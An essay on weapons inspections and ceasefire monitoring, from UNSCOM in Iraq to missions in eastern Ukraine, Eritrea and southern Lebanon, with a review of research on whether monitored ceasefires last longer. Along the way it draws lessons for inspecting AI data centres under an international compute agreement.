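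From September 1991 the United States flew a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over Iraq for UNSCOM. UNSCOM chose what to photograph and kept the film. It could not do this with American satellite pictures, which were so secret that only its chairman's office and chief inspectors could see them. One type of camera on the U-2 took detailed pictures of known sites, and another photographed large areas to find new buildings, roads and power lines. UNSCOM also used three helicopters for closer views.

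Iraq knew a good deal about avoiding satellite surveillance, partly because the United States had shared satellite pictures with it during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Its main uranium enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, stood inside a large military zone, so it didn't need its own fence, and its power came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. Western analysts saw no security fence or electricity supply, so they thought the plant unimportant. A government could hide a data centre's power supply in the same way.

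Before the war, American analysts had seen large saucer-shaped objects in pictures of Iraq and could not work out what they were. In June 1991 a human source gave IAEA inspectors information that helped identify them as magnets for calutrons, machines that send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so a collector can catch the lighter kind, which a bomb needs. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s, but hardly any of its photo analysts in 1991 knew the technology.

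Later that month inspectors saw calutrons on trucks at an army barracks, but Iraqi guards kept them out until the trucks had gone. With help from American satellites, UNSCOM followed the trucks to a military depot in Fallujah, and its New York headquarters sent the team there. The inspectors arrived as the trucks were leaving and photographed them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads. UNSCOM had needed the informant to make sense of the satellite pictures, and it needed inspectors on the ground to confirm what he said.

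Tips from governments could also be wrong. In July 1991 the United States reported undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base. A team reached Iraq within 48 hours and found decoys.

The most valuable informant was Kamil, who fled to Jordan in August 1995. He told UNSCOM that Iraq had put biological agents into missile warheads, and described a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm that it said belonged to Kamil, where they found crates of documents, videotapes, computer disks and weapons components. The inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that the biological programme existed, but they learned how far it had gone only after Kamil defected.

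### Arriving without notice

In a no-notice inspection, inspectors visit a site without warning the inspected party in advance. Before such a visit, an UNSCOM team studied a map of the site made from aerial photographs. It then took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts would not guess the destination until the last moment. On arrival, the inspectors usually told the workers to stay until the search was over, while helicopter crews watched the perimeter for anyone removing equipment. The team then searched the buildings, questioned the staff and sometimes took samples.

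Iraq sometimes knew about these visits in advance. Inspectors needed a helicopter to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that it could stand down its air defences. The teams tried to hide their destination by reserving a large block of airspace. Iraqi agents also bugged hotel rooms, tapped telephones and infiltrated UNSCOM's staff. At a meeting in Jordan with Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, Kamil recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own spies.

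By mid-1995 UNSCOM had inspected more than 200 sites that Iraq had not declared and that might have held chemical or biological weapons, according to *Verification in All Its Aspects*, a United Nations (1995) study by a group of government experts. The study found that detecting undeclared sites was significantly harder than checking what Iraq had declared. It also reported that UNSCOM and the IAEA considered inspections with little or no notice their most important tool, but that inspectors on the ground needed information from aircraft or other sources to know where to go.

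The early surprise visits revealed a great deal about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes. But after 1992, inspectors repeatedly found nothing at sites where national intelligence agencies suspected hidden weapons. Tucker gave Iraqi spying as one reason, and some sites looked as if they had been carefully cleaned out. Iraq had also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, so there was often nothing to find, and inspectors at an empty site could not tell whether weapons had been moved before they arrived or no longer existed.

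### Cameras, seals and air samplers

UNSCOM and the IAEA also had to watch factories that Iraq could legally keep but might misuse. Iraq refused this long-term monitoring until November 1993. Inspectors then put tags and tamper-proof seals on important equipment so they could tell on their next visit whether anyone had moved or opened it. Cameras triggered by heat or movement at chemical, biological and missile sites sent pictures by radio or telephone line to a monitoring centre in Baghdad. Air samplers at chemical plants collected traces for analysis.

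Monitoring was meant to make it harder and riskier for Iraq to resume banned weapons work. Ekeus worried that a factory could make chemical weapons for a month or two and then return to permitted work, so cameras ran between inspectors' visits. But they covered only the places where inspectors had installed them. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), from Sandia National Laboratories, warned that such equipment could not guarantee that no prohibited activity was taking place, or replace trained inspectors.

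### What is this machine for?

Al Hakam was a fermentation plant in the desert about 80 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Iraq said the plant made animal feed and a bacterial insecticide. The insecticide line included a spray drier, which turns a liquid into powder by spraying it into hot air. Insecticide particles must be heavy enough to settle on crops, but this drier could make the finer particles needed for a biological weapon, which hang in the air and reach deep into the lungs when inhaled.

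The drier and other technical evidence made UNSCOM suspicious, though the drier alone was not proof. Documents later confirmed the suspicion, and Iraq admitted that it had made thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at the plant. UNSCOM blew up the plant in June 1996.

Al Hakam lacked the safety equipment that a Western laboratory would use to contain dangerous germs, so many inspectors had wrongly concluded that Iraq could not have made weapons there. They had assumed that Iraq would protect its workers as a Western country would. The argument from the drier was better because it depended on how particles behave in air, which is the same in every country.

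Tucker does not discuss monitoring AI, but an AI inspector would face a similar problem with dual-use chips. The way the chips are connected might help show what they are used for. A large training run spreads one model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it usually needs very fast links throughout the system. A service that answers separate users can run on many small groups of chips with slower links between groups. If a company declared such a service but had paid for fast links across the whole building, inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

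This would be weaker evidence than the spray drier, because a company might buy fast links to keep its options open. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is running the model, so it looks a lot like ordinary use. An operator can also switch chips from one job to another in minutes by loading different software. In that respect a data centre is more like the chemical factory that Ekeus worried about, and inspectors would learn little from one visit about what it did the week before.

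Suitable inspectors would also be hard to find. Tucker says that the decisive clues at dual-use plants were subtle, and that only people who knew the production process and Iraq's history would notice them. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from national weapons laboratories, but many of the people who know how to train the largest AI models work for the companies that a monitor would inspect.

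### Large programmes and small ones

By late 1998 the two bodies had reached different levels of confidence. The IAEA had reported in October 1997 that it had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme. It saw no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or could still produce a significant amount of material for one. It added that any search of a whole country inevitably leaves some uncertainty. UNSCOM still considered Iraq's accounts of its missiles and chemical and biological weapons incomplete and inaccurate. It could not determine what had happened to about 4,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons, or to the 17 tons of growth medium.

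Nuclear programmes are harder to conceal than biological weapons programmes, partly because they need far more space. In Iraq, the IAEA supervised the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of nuclear factory floor. Åke Sellström, a former chief inspector, explains in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021) that a handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or dried anthrax would have threatened Iraq's neighbours. UNSCOM would therefore have had to rule out very small quantities in a large country, which it was never able to do.

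Monitoring an AI agreement that limits only the largest training runs would be more like the nuclear case. It will become more like the search for anthrax as the parties lower the limit to keep up with more efficient training.

### Borrowed intelligence and the charge of spying

UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its information. The UN had nothing comparable to states' own satellites and other intelligence systems, which states call national technical means. Ekeus wrote in the Carnegie collection that more than 30 governments gave UNSCOM intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly. UNSCOM had only two people to interpret aerial photographs, so Israeli analysts helped, although Israel was one of Iraq's main enemies.

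Tucker thought an inspection body should use such help but also have its own aircraft and analysts, so that its findings would not appear to be its suppliers' own. UNSCOM had gone some way towards this by 1996, when its own staff chose most of the suspect sites for no-notice visits.

That same year UNSCOM began using listening equipment inside Iraq because it suspected Iraq was moving hidden items to avoid inspectors. This required close cooperation with friendly governments. Ekeus admitted that there had been some clumsy attempts to use the system for other purposes. He said they yielded nothing of value and somewhat damaged UNSCOM's credibility, but he did not name the government responsible.

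In January 1998 Iraq stopped a team led by an American, Scott Ritter, and called him a spy, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). The Americans rejected the charge. Ekeus's admission shows that Iraq had some grounds for its wider complaint, though not that Ritter was a spy. In the Carnegie collection, Joseph Cirincione, who directed its non-proliferation work, concluded that UNSCOM eventually lost the support of an already divided Security Council because of its close relationship with Washington and reports of espionage. Sellström goes further, writing that Western intelligence agencies lost their objectivity because their governments wanted to topple Saddam, and that they supplied UNSCOM with endless stories of Iraqi violations.

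Iraq also had less and less reason to cooperate. The US Secretary of State said in March 1997 that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Dillon thought that such statements shattered Iraq's motivation. Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave in November 1997 and stopped cooperating in August 1998. After American and British threats, it promised that November to resume cooperation, but did not keep its promise. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018), part of a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, reports that the strikes used more than 425 cruise missiles and about 600 bombs.

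### Largely right, and still not believed

A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq refused to admit it until November 2002, when the United States was preparing for war. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, later described an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the range limit by about 30 kilometres and worked to have them dismantled. They found no stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

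A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003. The coalition's own search team reported in October that it had found no such weapons either. In 2005 an official US commission judged that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" about them.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* explains that in 1991 Saddam had ordered his officials to destroy the undeclared weapons in secret, along with most of the records that could have proved the destruction. He hoped this would make his false declarations true and bring a quick end to sanctions. Instead, Iraq had no convincing evidence when it later told the truth. After Kamil's defection, Iraq released much more information, and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded in retrospect that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, the new disclosures mainly convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at lying.

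According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), both further admissions and continued denial made it less likely that sanctions on Iraq would end. Saddam also struggled to control his subordinates, and some officials kept acting as if they had something to hide after he had ordered them to cooperate fully. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence in the Iraqi records for another common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran and Israel to think he still had the weapons.

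The inspectors knew only part of the truth, so it would be too simple to say that governments ignored it. The IAEA was right about the nuclear programme. UNSCOM was right that Iraq had lied and that its accounts did not add up, but it never said that Iraq had disarmed. In 2002 Stephen Black, who had worked at UNSCOM's headquarters, still thought that the remaining gaps might be the tips of icebergs. The 17 tons of growth medium were still listed as unresolved that year. Many people had come to assume that material missing from the accounts was hidden in Iraq.

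A calculation shows why clean inspections did so little to change this. Suppose an official puts the chance that Iraq has hidden weapons at 90 per cent and expects inspectors to miss such weapons 80 per cent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the official should lower the estimate only to about 88 per cent. If the official expected inspectors to miss the weapons only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 47 per cent. Iraq's earlier success at concealment had convinced people that inspectors missed a lot, so every later report of finding nothing was weaker evidence that Iraq had no weapons.

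Some people would probably not have changed their minds whatever the inspectors found. President George W. Bush said in an interview in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go. Before the war, one paper from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that imperfect inspections would create a false sense of security, as they had before 1990. Another warned that governments would lose the will to keep monitoring Iraq if inspectors found little and declared their work complete. People who held these views saw a clean report as a danger, so more thorough inspections would not have reassured them.

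The parties to an AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by testing their inspectors before relying on them. For example, a country could secretly stage a practice violation in one of its own data centres and see whether the inspectors find it. After enough trials, the parties would have a rough idea of how far to trust a report that finds no violations. They should also agree in advance on what evidence would show compliance and what a country would gain by providing it.

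Inspectors would also need a rule that nobody may destroy chips or computing records without a witness. A government that secretly scrapped its undeclared chips would, like Iraq, have no way to prove it was telling the truth. Confirming that a prohibited model was gone would be harder still, because inspectors could watch an engineer delete one copy and not know whether another existed.

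## What happens when a party obstructs the monitors or withdraws consent?

The Security Council imposed inspectors on Iraq after a military defeat, and Iraq obstructed them. Most ceasefire monitors are invited, so a party that no longer wants them can block a road, ground their helicopters or tell them to leave. The OSCE mission in eastern Ukraine and the UN mission between Ethiopia and Eritrea both ended after a government turned against them. The UN force in southern Lebanon is about to end even though Lebanon wants it to stay.

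### Eastern Ukraine, 2014 to 2022

The OSCE sent its Special Monitoring Mission of unarmed civilians to Ukraine in March 2014, as separatists backed by Russia were taking over parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. After the Minsk ceasefire agreements of 2014 and 2015, the monitors watched a front line about 500 kilometres long and checked whether both sides had pulled back their heavy weapons. The OSCE decides by consensus, so all 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine, had approved the mission. Its mandate promised safe and secure access to the whole country.

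In practice, monitors could see little at night or beyond a closed checkpoint, so the mission added equipment. *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) describes this equipment and what the parties did to it.

| Equipment | What it added | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | A view 3 to 5 km ahead of a patrol | Gunfire and jamming; armed men seized one at gunpoint in 2017 |
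| Mid-range drones | A range of 15 to 30 km | Gunfire and jamming |
| Long-range drones | A range of 160 km, with infrared cameras for night flights | Jamming and surface-to-air missiles |
| 24 ground cameras | A constant watch on crossing points and places of frequent fighting | Spotlights and lasers aimed at the lens |

The mission's cameras stood on masts about six metres high and sent encrypted pictures by satellite to a control room in Kyiv. By April 2021 they had recorded 279,000 ceasefire violations, about a fifth of the mission's total, according to *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (2025), a study by Charap, Haberman and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. The mission also received satellite images, mostly through the European Union.

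Drones were even more useful for finding weapons. Between July and September 2019, long-range drones found 44 per cent of the weapons detected where the agreements prohibited them. Foot and vehicle patrols found 34 per cent, small drones 14 per cent and satellites 7 per cent.

In the early years, someone shot at or jammed the mission's drones almost twice a week. These attacks, together with slow contract negotiations, grounded the long-range drones for more than 18 months, until March 2018. The mission then lost three of them between October 2018 and April 2019. The long-range drones had taken almost 17 per cent of its budget in 2016. At first, the contractor that supplied them bore the cost of any losses, but later the OSCE had to share the risk.

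Jamming is comparatively easy. A drone works out its position from faint GPS signals, which a transmitter on the ground can drown out with noise on the same frequency. According to the OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021* (2021), jamming prevented a long-range drone from taking off on 6 April 2021, the first such case since long-range flights began in 2014. The OSCE calculated that 62.5 per cent of long-range flights had met interference over the previous two months. On 29 June, the mission lost another drone to jamming during an attempted landing.

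Guards also stopped patrols on the ground. In 2020 this happened almost 850 times, not counting roads closed because of mines, and 96 per cent of the cases were in separatist areas. Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021) quotes these figures from the OSCE's annual report. Fortnightly figures for 2021 suggest a similar rate of about 900 restrictions a year. The OSCE (2021) recorded 36 in one fortnight, 33 in a fortnight that October, and 35 in the next. In the same three fortnights it recorded 114, 144 and 121 cases of jamming or probable jamming, or about nine a day.

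Russia was one of the states that the OSCE mission in Ukraine was watching, and it could end the mission by refusing to extend its mandate. This helps explain why the monitors avoided saying who had committed a violation, according to Verjee and Sticher in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*. On 23 February 2022, the mission recorded hundreds of ceasefire violations, and one of its drones again encountered jamming. Russia invaded the next day and the foreign staff left the country, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine*. Russia refused to extend the mandate at the end of March, and the OSCE announced the mission's closure four weeks later. Some Ukrainian employees could not leave as easily as the foreign staff. Separatist authorities arrested three of them that April, and courts later gave them long prison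 sentences.

### Ethiopia and Eritrea, 2000 to 2008

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 in which tens of thousands of people died. Under the agreements that ended it, Eritrea kept its army out of a strip 25 kilometres wide on its own side of the border, called the Temporary Security Zone. The UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE) monitored the zone with up to 4,200 troops and observers. In April 2002 an international commission ruled on the border and placed the disputed town of Badme in Eritrea. Ethiopia refused to carry out the ruling, and Eritrea grew angry that the UN did not enforce it.

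In October 2005 Eritrea banned UN helicopters from its airspace and stopped UN vehicles from patrolling at night. The helicopters had carried observers across country with few roads and evacuated the wounded. Commanders could not leave soldiers at remote posts in mined country without medical evacuation, so UNMEE abandoned 18 of its 40 posts within weeks. The UN estimated that it could now monitor only about 40 per cent of the zone.

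The Security Council responded in November with resolution 1640, which demanded that Eritrea lift the restrictions and threatened sanctions if it did not. Two weeks later, Eritrea ordered the mission's American, Canadian, European and Russian staff to leave within ten days. The Council never imposed those sanctions over the flight ban. UNMEE stayed in a weaker form, and in October 2006 it could still report that Eritrea had moved about 1,500 soldiers and 14 tanks into the zone.

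Eritrea got rid of UNMEE without attacking it, by cutting off the mission's fuel in December 2007. By February UNMEE had so little fuel left that it began to pull its troops out of the zone. The Security Council closed the mission on 31 July 2008.

Eritrea seems to have wanted leverage at least as much as secrecy. It had won its case before the border commission, and it used its consent to the peacekeepers to press the UN to enforce the ruling. Obstruction is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden violation than it first appears, because a state may obstruct monitors over a dispute unrelated to what they are monitoring.

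### Southern Lebanon, 1978 to 2026

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) dates from 1978. Its task grew after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran. In resolution 1701, the Security Council directed UNIFIL to monitor the end of the fighting and help the Lebanese army keep the land between the Israeli border and the Litani river free of other groups' weapons.

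UNIFIL did not enter private property without credible evidence of a violation there, such as signs of an imminent attack from that property. Hezbollah could therefore keep weapons in houses, because the peacekeepers usually could not get the evidence they needed to enter a house without first going inside.

In December 2018 Israel announced that Hezbollah had dug tunnels under the border. UNIFIL confirmed that the tunnels existed and that some crossed into Israel, which violated resolution 1701. One began beneath a concrete-block factory in the Lebanese village of Kafr Kila. When Israeli engineers pumped liquid cement into their end of that tunnel, it came out at the factory. UNIFIL had established the violation but could not inspect the place where the tunnel started, because Lebanon treated the factory as private property and did not let the peacekeepers in despite repeated requests.

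UNIFIL missed much more than this. When Israeli troops entered southern Lebanon in 2024, they found bunkers and weapons close to UN posts. After the ceasefire that November, with Hezbollah weakened and the Lebanese army moving south, UNIFIL found more than 200 weapons caches within about six months. Better access probably explains much of the difference, since the force had roughly the same soldiers and equipment as before.

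Israel considers UNIFIL a failure because Hezbollah armed itself in the area the mission patrolled. *The Evolution of Terrorism in Areas Under the Mandate of Peacekeeping Forces* (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2026), written for an Israeli think tank, makes this case and blames poor local intelligence, restrictive rules and the lack of any power to enforce. UNIFIL's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, replies that his mandate was to support the Lebanese army, not to disarm Hezbollah (*UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). He is right about the mandate, but that does not mean the monitoring worked. For years the Security Council received regular reports from people who could not enter the most important places in the area.

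In August 2025, under pressure from the United States and Israel, the Security Council voted to end UNIFIL's mandate on 31 December 2026. A new war between Israel and Hezbollah broke out in March 2026, and Israeli forces now occupy large parts of the south. In November the Council expressed support for the mission but announced no replacement (Kossaify, 2026, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*). France, the United States, Lebanon and Israel have competing plans for what should follow (Ya Libnan, 2026, *UN peacekeepers to exit Lebanon after nearly 50 years, watch*). Lebanon wants another UN presence as a buffer. The deadline still stood on 3 December (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан*). The 7,500 peacekeepers are due to start leaving on 1 January.

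Lebanon's consent was therefore not enough to keep the monitors there. Eritrea was able to end the UN mission because it was the host, and Russia was able to end the OSCE mission in Ukraine because it was an OSCE member. In Lebanon, the decisive pressure came from the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, and its ally Israel, Lebanon's neighbour.

### From delay to expulsion

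The mildest way to obstruct monitors is to make them wait. On 27 October 2021, armed separatists held up an OSCE patrol for 98 minutes at the Stanytsia Luhanska bridge before it crossed. The OSCE recorded the delay because its mandate required it to report every restriction on its movement, though it did not count such delays as ceasefire violations. A single delay proves little, since guards may be waiting for orders.

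Monitors lose more when they are refused access to a place, but the way guards refuse can be informative. At a checkpoint near Novoazovsk, armed men turned back a patrol and cited "orders from superiors" while civilian cars drove through in both directions, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM reports on freedom of movement restrictions in Donbas*. The monitors could at least tell that the road was passable and that someone had decided to keep them off it. At another checkpoint the guards cited mine clearance, which is harder to dismiss because a mine had killed a member of an OSCE patrol in 2017.

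Monitors could often use drones to see beyond a closed checkpoint, so the mission could compare where it was obstructed with where it found weapons. In the third quarter of 2019, separatist areas accounted for 92 per cent of the restrictions on movement and 80 per cent of the weapons found in prohibited places. This supports the view that the separatists were hiding weapons, although it does not show what was behind any particular checkpoint. The separatists' true share of these weapons may have been higher, because monitors had less access to their side.

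In 2017, Ukraine's foreign ministry said the restrictions were obviously meant to conceal Russia's responsibility, according to Ukrinform's *Kyiv demands Moscow stop intimidating OSCE observers* (2017). The OSCE did not make this accusation. It published regular reports on obstruction, and its leaders raised the problem with member states in Vienna, but the restrictions did not ease.

Eritrea's ban on helicopters did more damage to monitoring than most of the attacks on monitoring equipment in Ukraine. UNMEE lost more than half its coverage in a few weeks, while the OSCE mission kept flying through years of gunfire and jamming. The Security Council treated the ban as a serious breach of Eritrea's obligations to the mission, but not as proof that Eritrea was hiding troops.

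An attack on monitoring equipment leaves a gap in the record, but its time and place can suggest who was responsible and why. On 27 October 2018, somebody jammed one of the mission's long-range drones near the Russian border, then brought it down after it had spotted something. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, a Ukrainian organisation, thinks the motive was clear, since the mission's drones had repeatedly filmed Russian military trucks there at night, on dirt roads with no border post. France and Germany, which had helped negotiate the ceasefire, said the evidence pointed to Russia and the separatists.

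Most cases were less clear. Both sides shot at drones, and on one day in 2021 the mission lost one to gunfire near a government-held village and another to jamming near a separatist-held one. Jamming is particularly hard to trace. The mission's long-range drones flew from a base on the government side, about 25 kilometres behind the line, and the OSCE noted that the signals disrupting them at the base could have come from anywhere within tens of kilometres. That area included territory held by both sides.

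Expelled monitors can report nothing new, and their earlier findings soon go out of date. Everyone can see an expulsion and who ordered it, but it does not always show what the government wanted to conceal. Eritrea expelled Western and Russian staff in response to the Security Council's demands, and Russia's army was already deep inside Ukraine by the time Russia ended the OSCE mission.

### Should interference count as a violation?

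Jamming the OSCE's drones was not in itself a breach of the Minsk agreements, and nobody was punished for it. Charap and colleagues at RAND recommend that any future ceasefire in Ukraine make interference with monitors' sensors a violation, with quick, public penalties. They do not want to rely on informal restraint, because soldiers may hesitate to shoot a human monitor but not a camera. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the same recommendation.

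This rule would work only if monitors could show that interference was deliberate. Soldiers in Ukraine have good reason to jam drones, because they often cannot tell a monitor's drone from an attack drone. Charap and colleagues therefore suggest telling both sides in advance about flights by large drones, so that a party that jams one cannot claim to have mistaken it for an enemy's. They would also equip some drones to locate jammers. If two receivers in different places each measure the direction of the jamming signal, the transmitter is roughly where lines drawn in those directions cross.

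Kemp would go further and have both armies pull their jammers and air defences back from a demilitarised zone. He would also reserve radio channels for the monitors and give every authorised drone a digital signature that both sides could check. The UN's disarmament research institute has since published *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), which sets out options for mediators and monitors.

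A good objection to the rule is that if a party can be punished for interfering with a sensor, its safest course may be to refuse the sensor. Neither RAND nor Kemp makes this argument, but Kemp gives a basis for it when he warns that parties may reject equipment they find intrusive, and that the line between monitoring and spying was a fine one in Ukraine. Even a party that meant to comply might worry about being blamed for its opponent's jamming.

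Kemp proposes that a party that rejects advanced sensors should accept more human monitors, and one that objects to large numbers of people should accept more sensors. He also points out that a sensor on a party's own side of the line is most likely to catch the other side's violations, which gives each party a selfish reason to accept some. These are reasonable incentives for a government that wants the ceasefire to last. If a government refuses both people and sensors, the other side at least learns of the refusal before it has given anything up.

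The trade could also apply after the agreement is in force, although this is an inference from Kemp's idea, not his proposal. If jamming forced a drone to turn back, the monitors would automatically gain the right to send a patrol to the same place within a day, whoever was responsible. Jamming would then delay the monitors by at most a day, and they would not need to find the transmitter before sending the patrol. Penalties could be reserved for cases in which they had found it. The mission in Ukraine faced nine cases of jamming a day and could not have sent a patrol after every one, so it would have had to choose the most important.

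### What a state could do to AI inspectors

None of these writers discusses AI inspections, but a government could obstruct inspectors at a data centre in much the same ways.

| Step | What the state could do | What other states would see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keep inspectors at the gate for security checks | Nothing, unless the inspectors publish when they arrived and when they got in |
| Denial of a place | Close one hall, citing military work or trade secrets | The building in satellite images, but the refusal only if inspectors report it |
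| Denial of a tool | Forbid power meters or devices that record what chips are doing | The refusal, if the agreement lists the equipment that inspectors may use and they report it |
| Attack on equipment | Disconnect a sensor or feed it false readings | A gap, if all parties receive the data directly; false readings might go unnoticed |
| Expulsion | Cancel the inspectors' visas or leave the agreement | The departure at once, but little of what happens inside afterwards |

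Delay would be a more serious problem for AI inspectors than it was for monitors in Ukraine. The 98 minutes the OSCE patrol lost at the bridge would be ample time to stop a prohibited training run and start a permitted job. Delay is also the kind of obstruction that other governments are least likely to notice. The OSCE published restrictions on its patrols, even short ones. If an AI inspectorate reported only in confidence, parties could get away with small obstructions much more easily.

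A refusal to open a particular hall could easily follow the Lebanese pattern, with the government saying that it had no objection to an inspection but that the company that owned the data centre did. If the inspectors also needed credible evidence before they could enter, they would be in the same position as UNIFIL outside the factory at Kafr Kila. To prevent this, the parties would have to promise access to private buildings in the agreement itself and change their own laws so that they could keep that promise.

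AI inspectors would find it easier than the OSCE did in Ukraine to work out who had interfered with their equipment. A jammer there could be on either side of the front, but a sensor inside a locked data centre is controlled by one government and one company. If it stops transmitting, one of them is probably responsible, although the cause could still be a power cut or a fault. False readings are more worrying than outages, because a jammed drone is obviously not working, while a meter that shows a plausible but false figure gives inspectors no reason to investigate.

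Like Eritrea, a government might also suspend inspections to gain leverage in another dispute, perhaps one over trade restrictions on chips. Other states could not tell from the suspension alone whether the government was hiding a training run. Almost 34 months passed between Eritrea's helicopter ban and the closure of UNMEE, while the Security Council made demands that it did not enforce. In that time, ten thousand AI chips of the 2023 generation, running at the ideal rate in the earlier arithmetic, could complete eight successive training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The other parties would therefore need to agree beforehand on what they would do within weeks of losing access.

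## Does monitoring make parties keep their agreements?

Egypt and Israel let American monitors work in the Sinai, and the truce held. Eritrea and the separatists in eastern Ukraine obstructed their monitors, and both missions ended badly. Cases like these suggest that monitoring helps when the parties allow it, but those parties might have kept their agreements anyway. Researchers have therefore compared many ceasefires, with and without monitors, to see which last longer.

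### Monitored ceasefires last longer

By one estimate, about 70 per cent of ceasefires include no arrangement for monitoring or verification. *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Gothenburg, cites a similar figure, that roughly a third of the 2,107 ceasefires reached worldwide between 1989 and 2018 formally provided for monitoring. In some of those, the monitors never arrived.

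Most later work builds on *Peace Time* (2004), by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna. She measured how long ceasefires between states lasted, using cases from 1946 to 1998. Ceasefires with monitors tended to last longer, as did those with related measures such as peacekeepers and demilitarised zones. The more of these measures an agreement contained, the longer it tended to last. Fortna also studied the conflicts between Israel and Syria and between India and Pakistan in depth.

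Civil wars are now more common than wars between states, and one side may be a rebel group with no capital, no embassy and loose control of its fighters. In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* (2021), Clayton and Sticher extended the comparison to these conflicts by recording the terms of every written civil-war ceasefire between 1990 and 2019 and using data on violence to see how well the fighting stopped. Verjee reports that they found the same relationship as Fortna. Statistical work of this kind is still fairly new. *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research on civil-war ceasefires as largely case studies and guidance notes.

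Verjee cites more recent work by Govinda Clayton in which the presence of third-party monitors is the factor most strongly correlated with how long a ceasefire lasts. This ranking doesn't measure how many months of peace monitors add.

These results have several limitations. A database of written agreements records what the parties promised, so it can count a ceasefire as monitored even if no monitors came. Monitors also tend to come with other measures, so it is hard to tell how much of the longer peace is due to the monitors. A ceasefire can also end without failing. Truces for holidays, elections or aid deliveries are meant to be short and are unlikely to be monitored. Counting their planned end as a breakdown makes unmonitored ceasefires look worse than they are, so researchers need to repeat their tests without these truces.

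Buchanan and colleagues also state in their practitioners' report that monitored ceasefires are significantly more durable, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Clayton co-wrote both this report and the civil-war study, so the report is not independent confirmation.

### Who accepts monitors?

A more basic difficulty is the selection problem. The parties and outside powers decide which ceasefires get monitors, and their reasons may also affect how long a ceasefire lasts.

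Suppose there are 100 ceasefires. In 50 of them both sides want peace, and 80 per cent of these last five years. In the other 50 at least one side plans to fight again, and only 20 per cent last that long. Suppose also that monitors make no difference, but that the parties accept them in 40 of the first group and only 10 of the second. Of the 50 monitored ceasefires, 34 will last five years, compared with 16 of the 50 unmonitored ones. Monitoring will appear to double the success rate only because parties that want peace are more likely to accept monitors.

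The error can also make helpful monitoring look harmful. Suppose monitors raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points everywhere, but outside powers send them mainly to the hard cases, so that 40 of the unwilling pairs have monitors and only 10 of the willing pairs do. Then 26 of the 50 monitored ceasefires will last, compared with 34 of the 50 unmonitored ones.

Both kinds of selection seem to happen. Buchanan and colleagues say that monitoring normally requires parties that want to maintain the ceasefire and expect the peace process to advance, which would make monitors look more effective than they are. But they also describe missions meant to contain a conflict when the parties are not ready for peace, which would make monitors look less effective. Their best example is the OSCE mission in Ukraine. They call it a paradox that monitoring is often most needed where it is least likely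 to work.

Fortna controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, such as how decisively the war ended, how destructive it was and whether the same states had fought before, which allows a fairer comparison between ceasefires that started with similar prospects. Clayton and Sticher argue that parties face different bargaining problems at different stages of a war and design three classes of ceasefire to address them, so a ceasefire's effect depends on its purpose as well as its contents. Separating the effect of purpose from the effect of contents removes some of the bias.

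Neither method can fully measure what the parties intend. The Kroc Institute's *Nathan and Sethi publish article in International Studies Review* describes a framework that Laurie Nathan and Ajay Sethi built from the views of ceasefire practitioners. The framework traces the risk of failure to the quality of the arrangements, the parties' satisfaction with them and the parties' will to end the conflict by negotiation. Researchers can read the arrangements in the text of the agreement, but they have to infer the parties' satisfaction and will from other evidence. Two governments that badly want peace may both accept monitors and keep the ceasefire, and data on battle deaths and past wars can't fully capture how much they want it.

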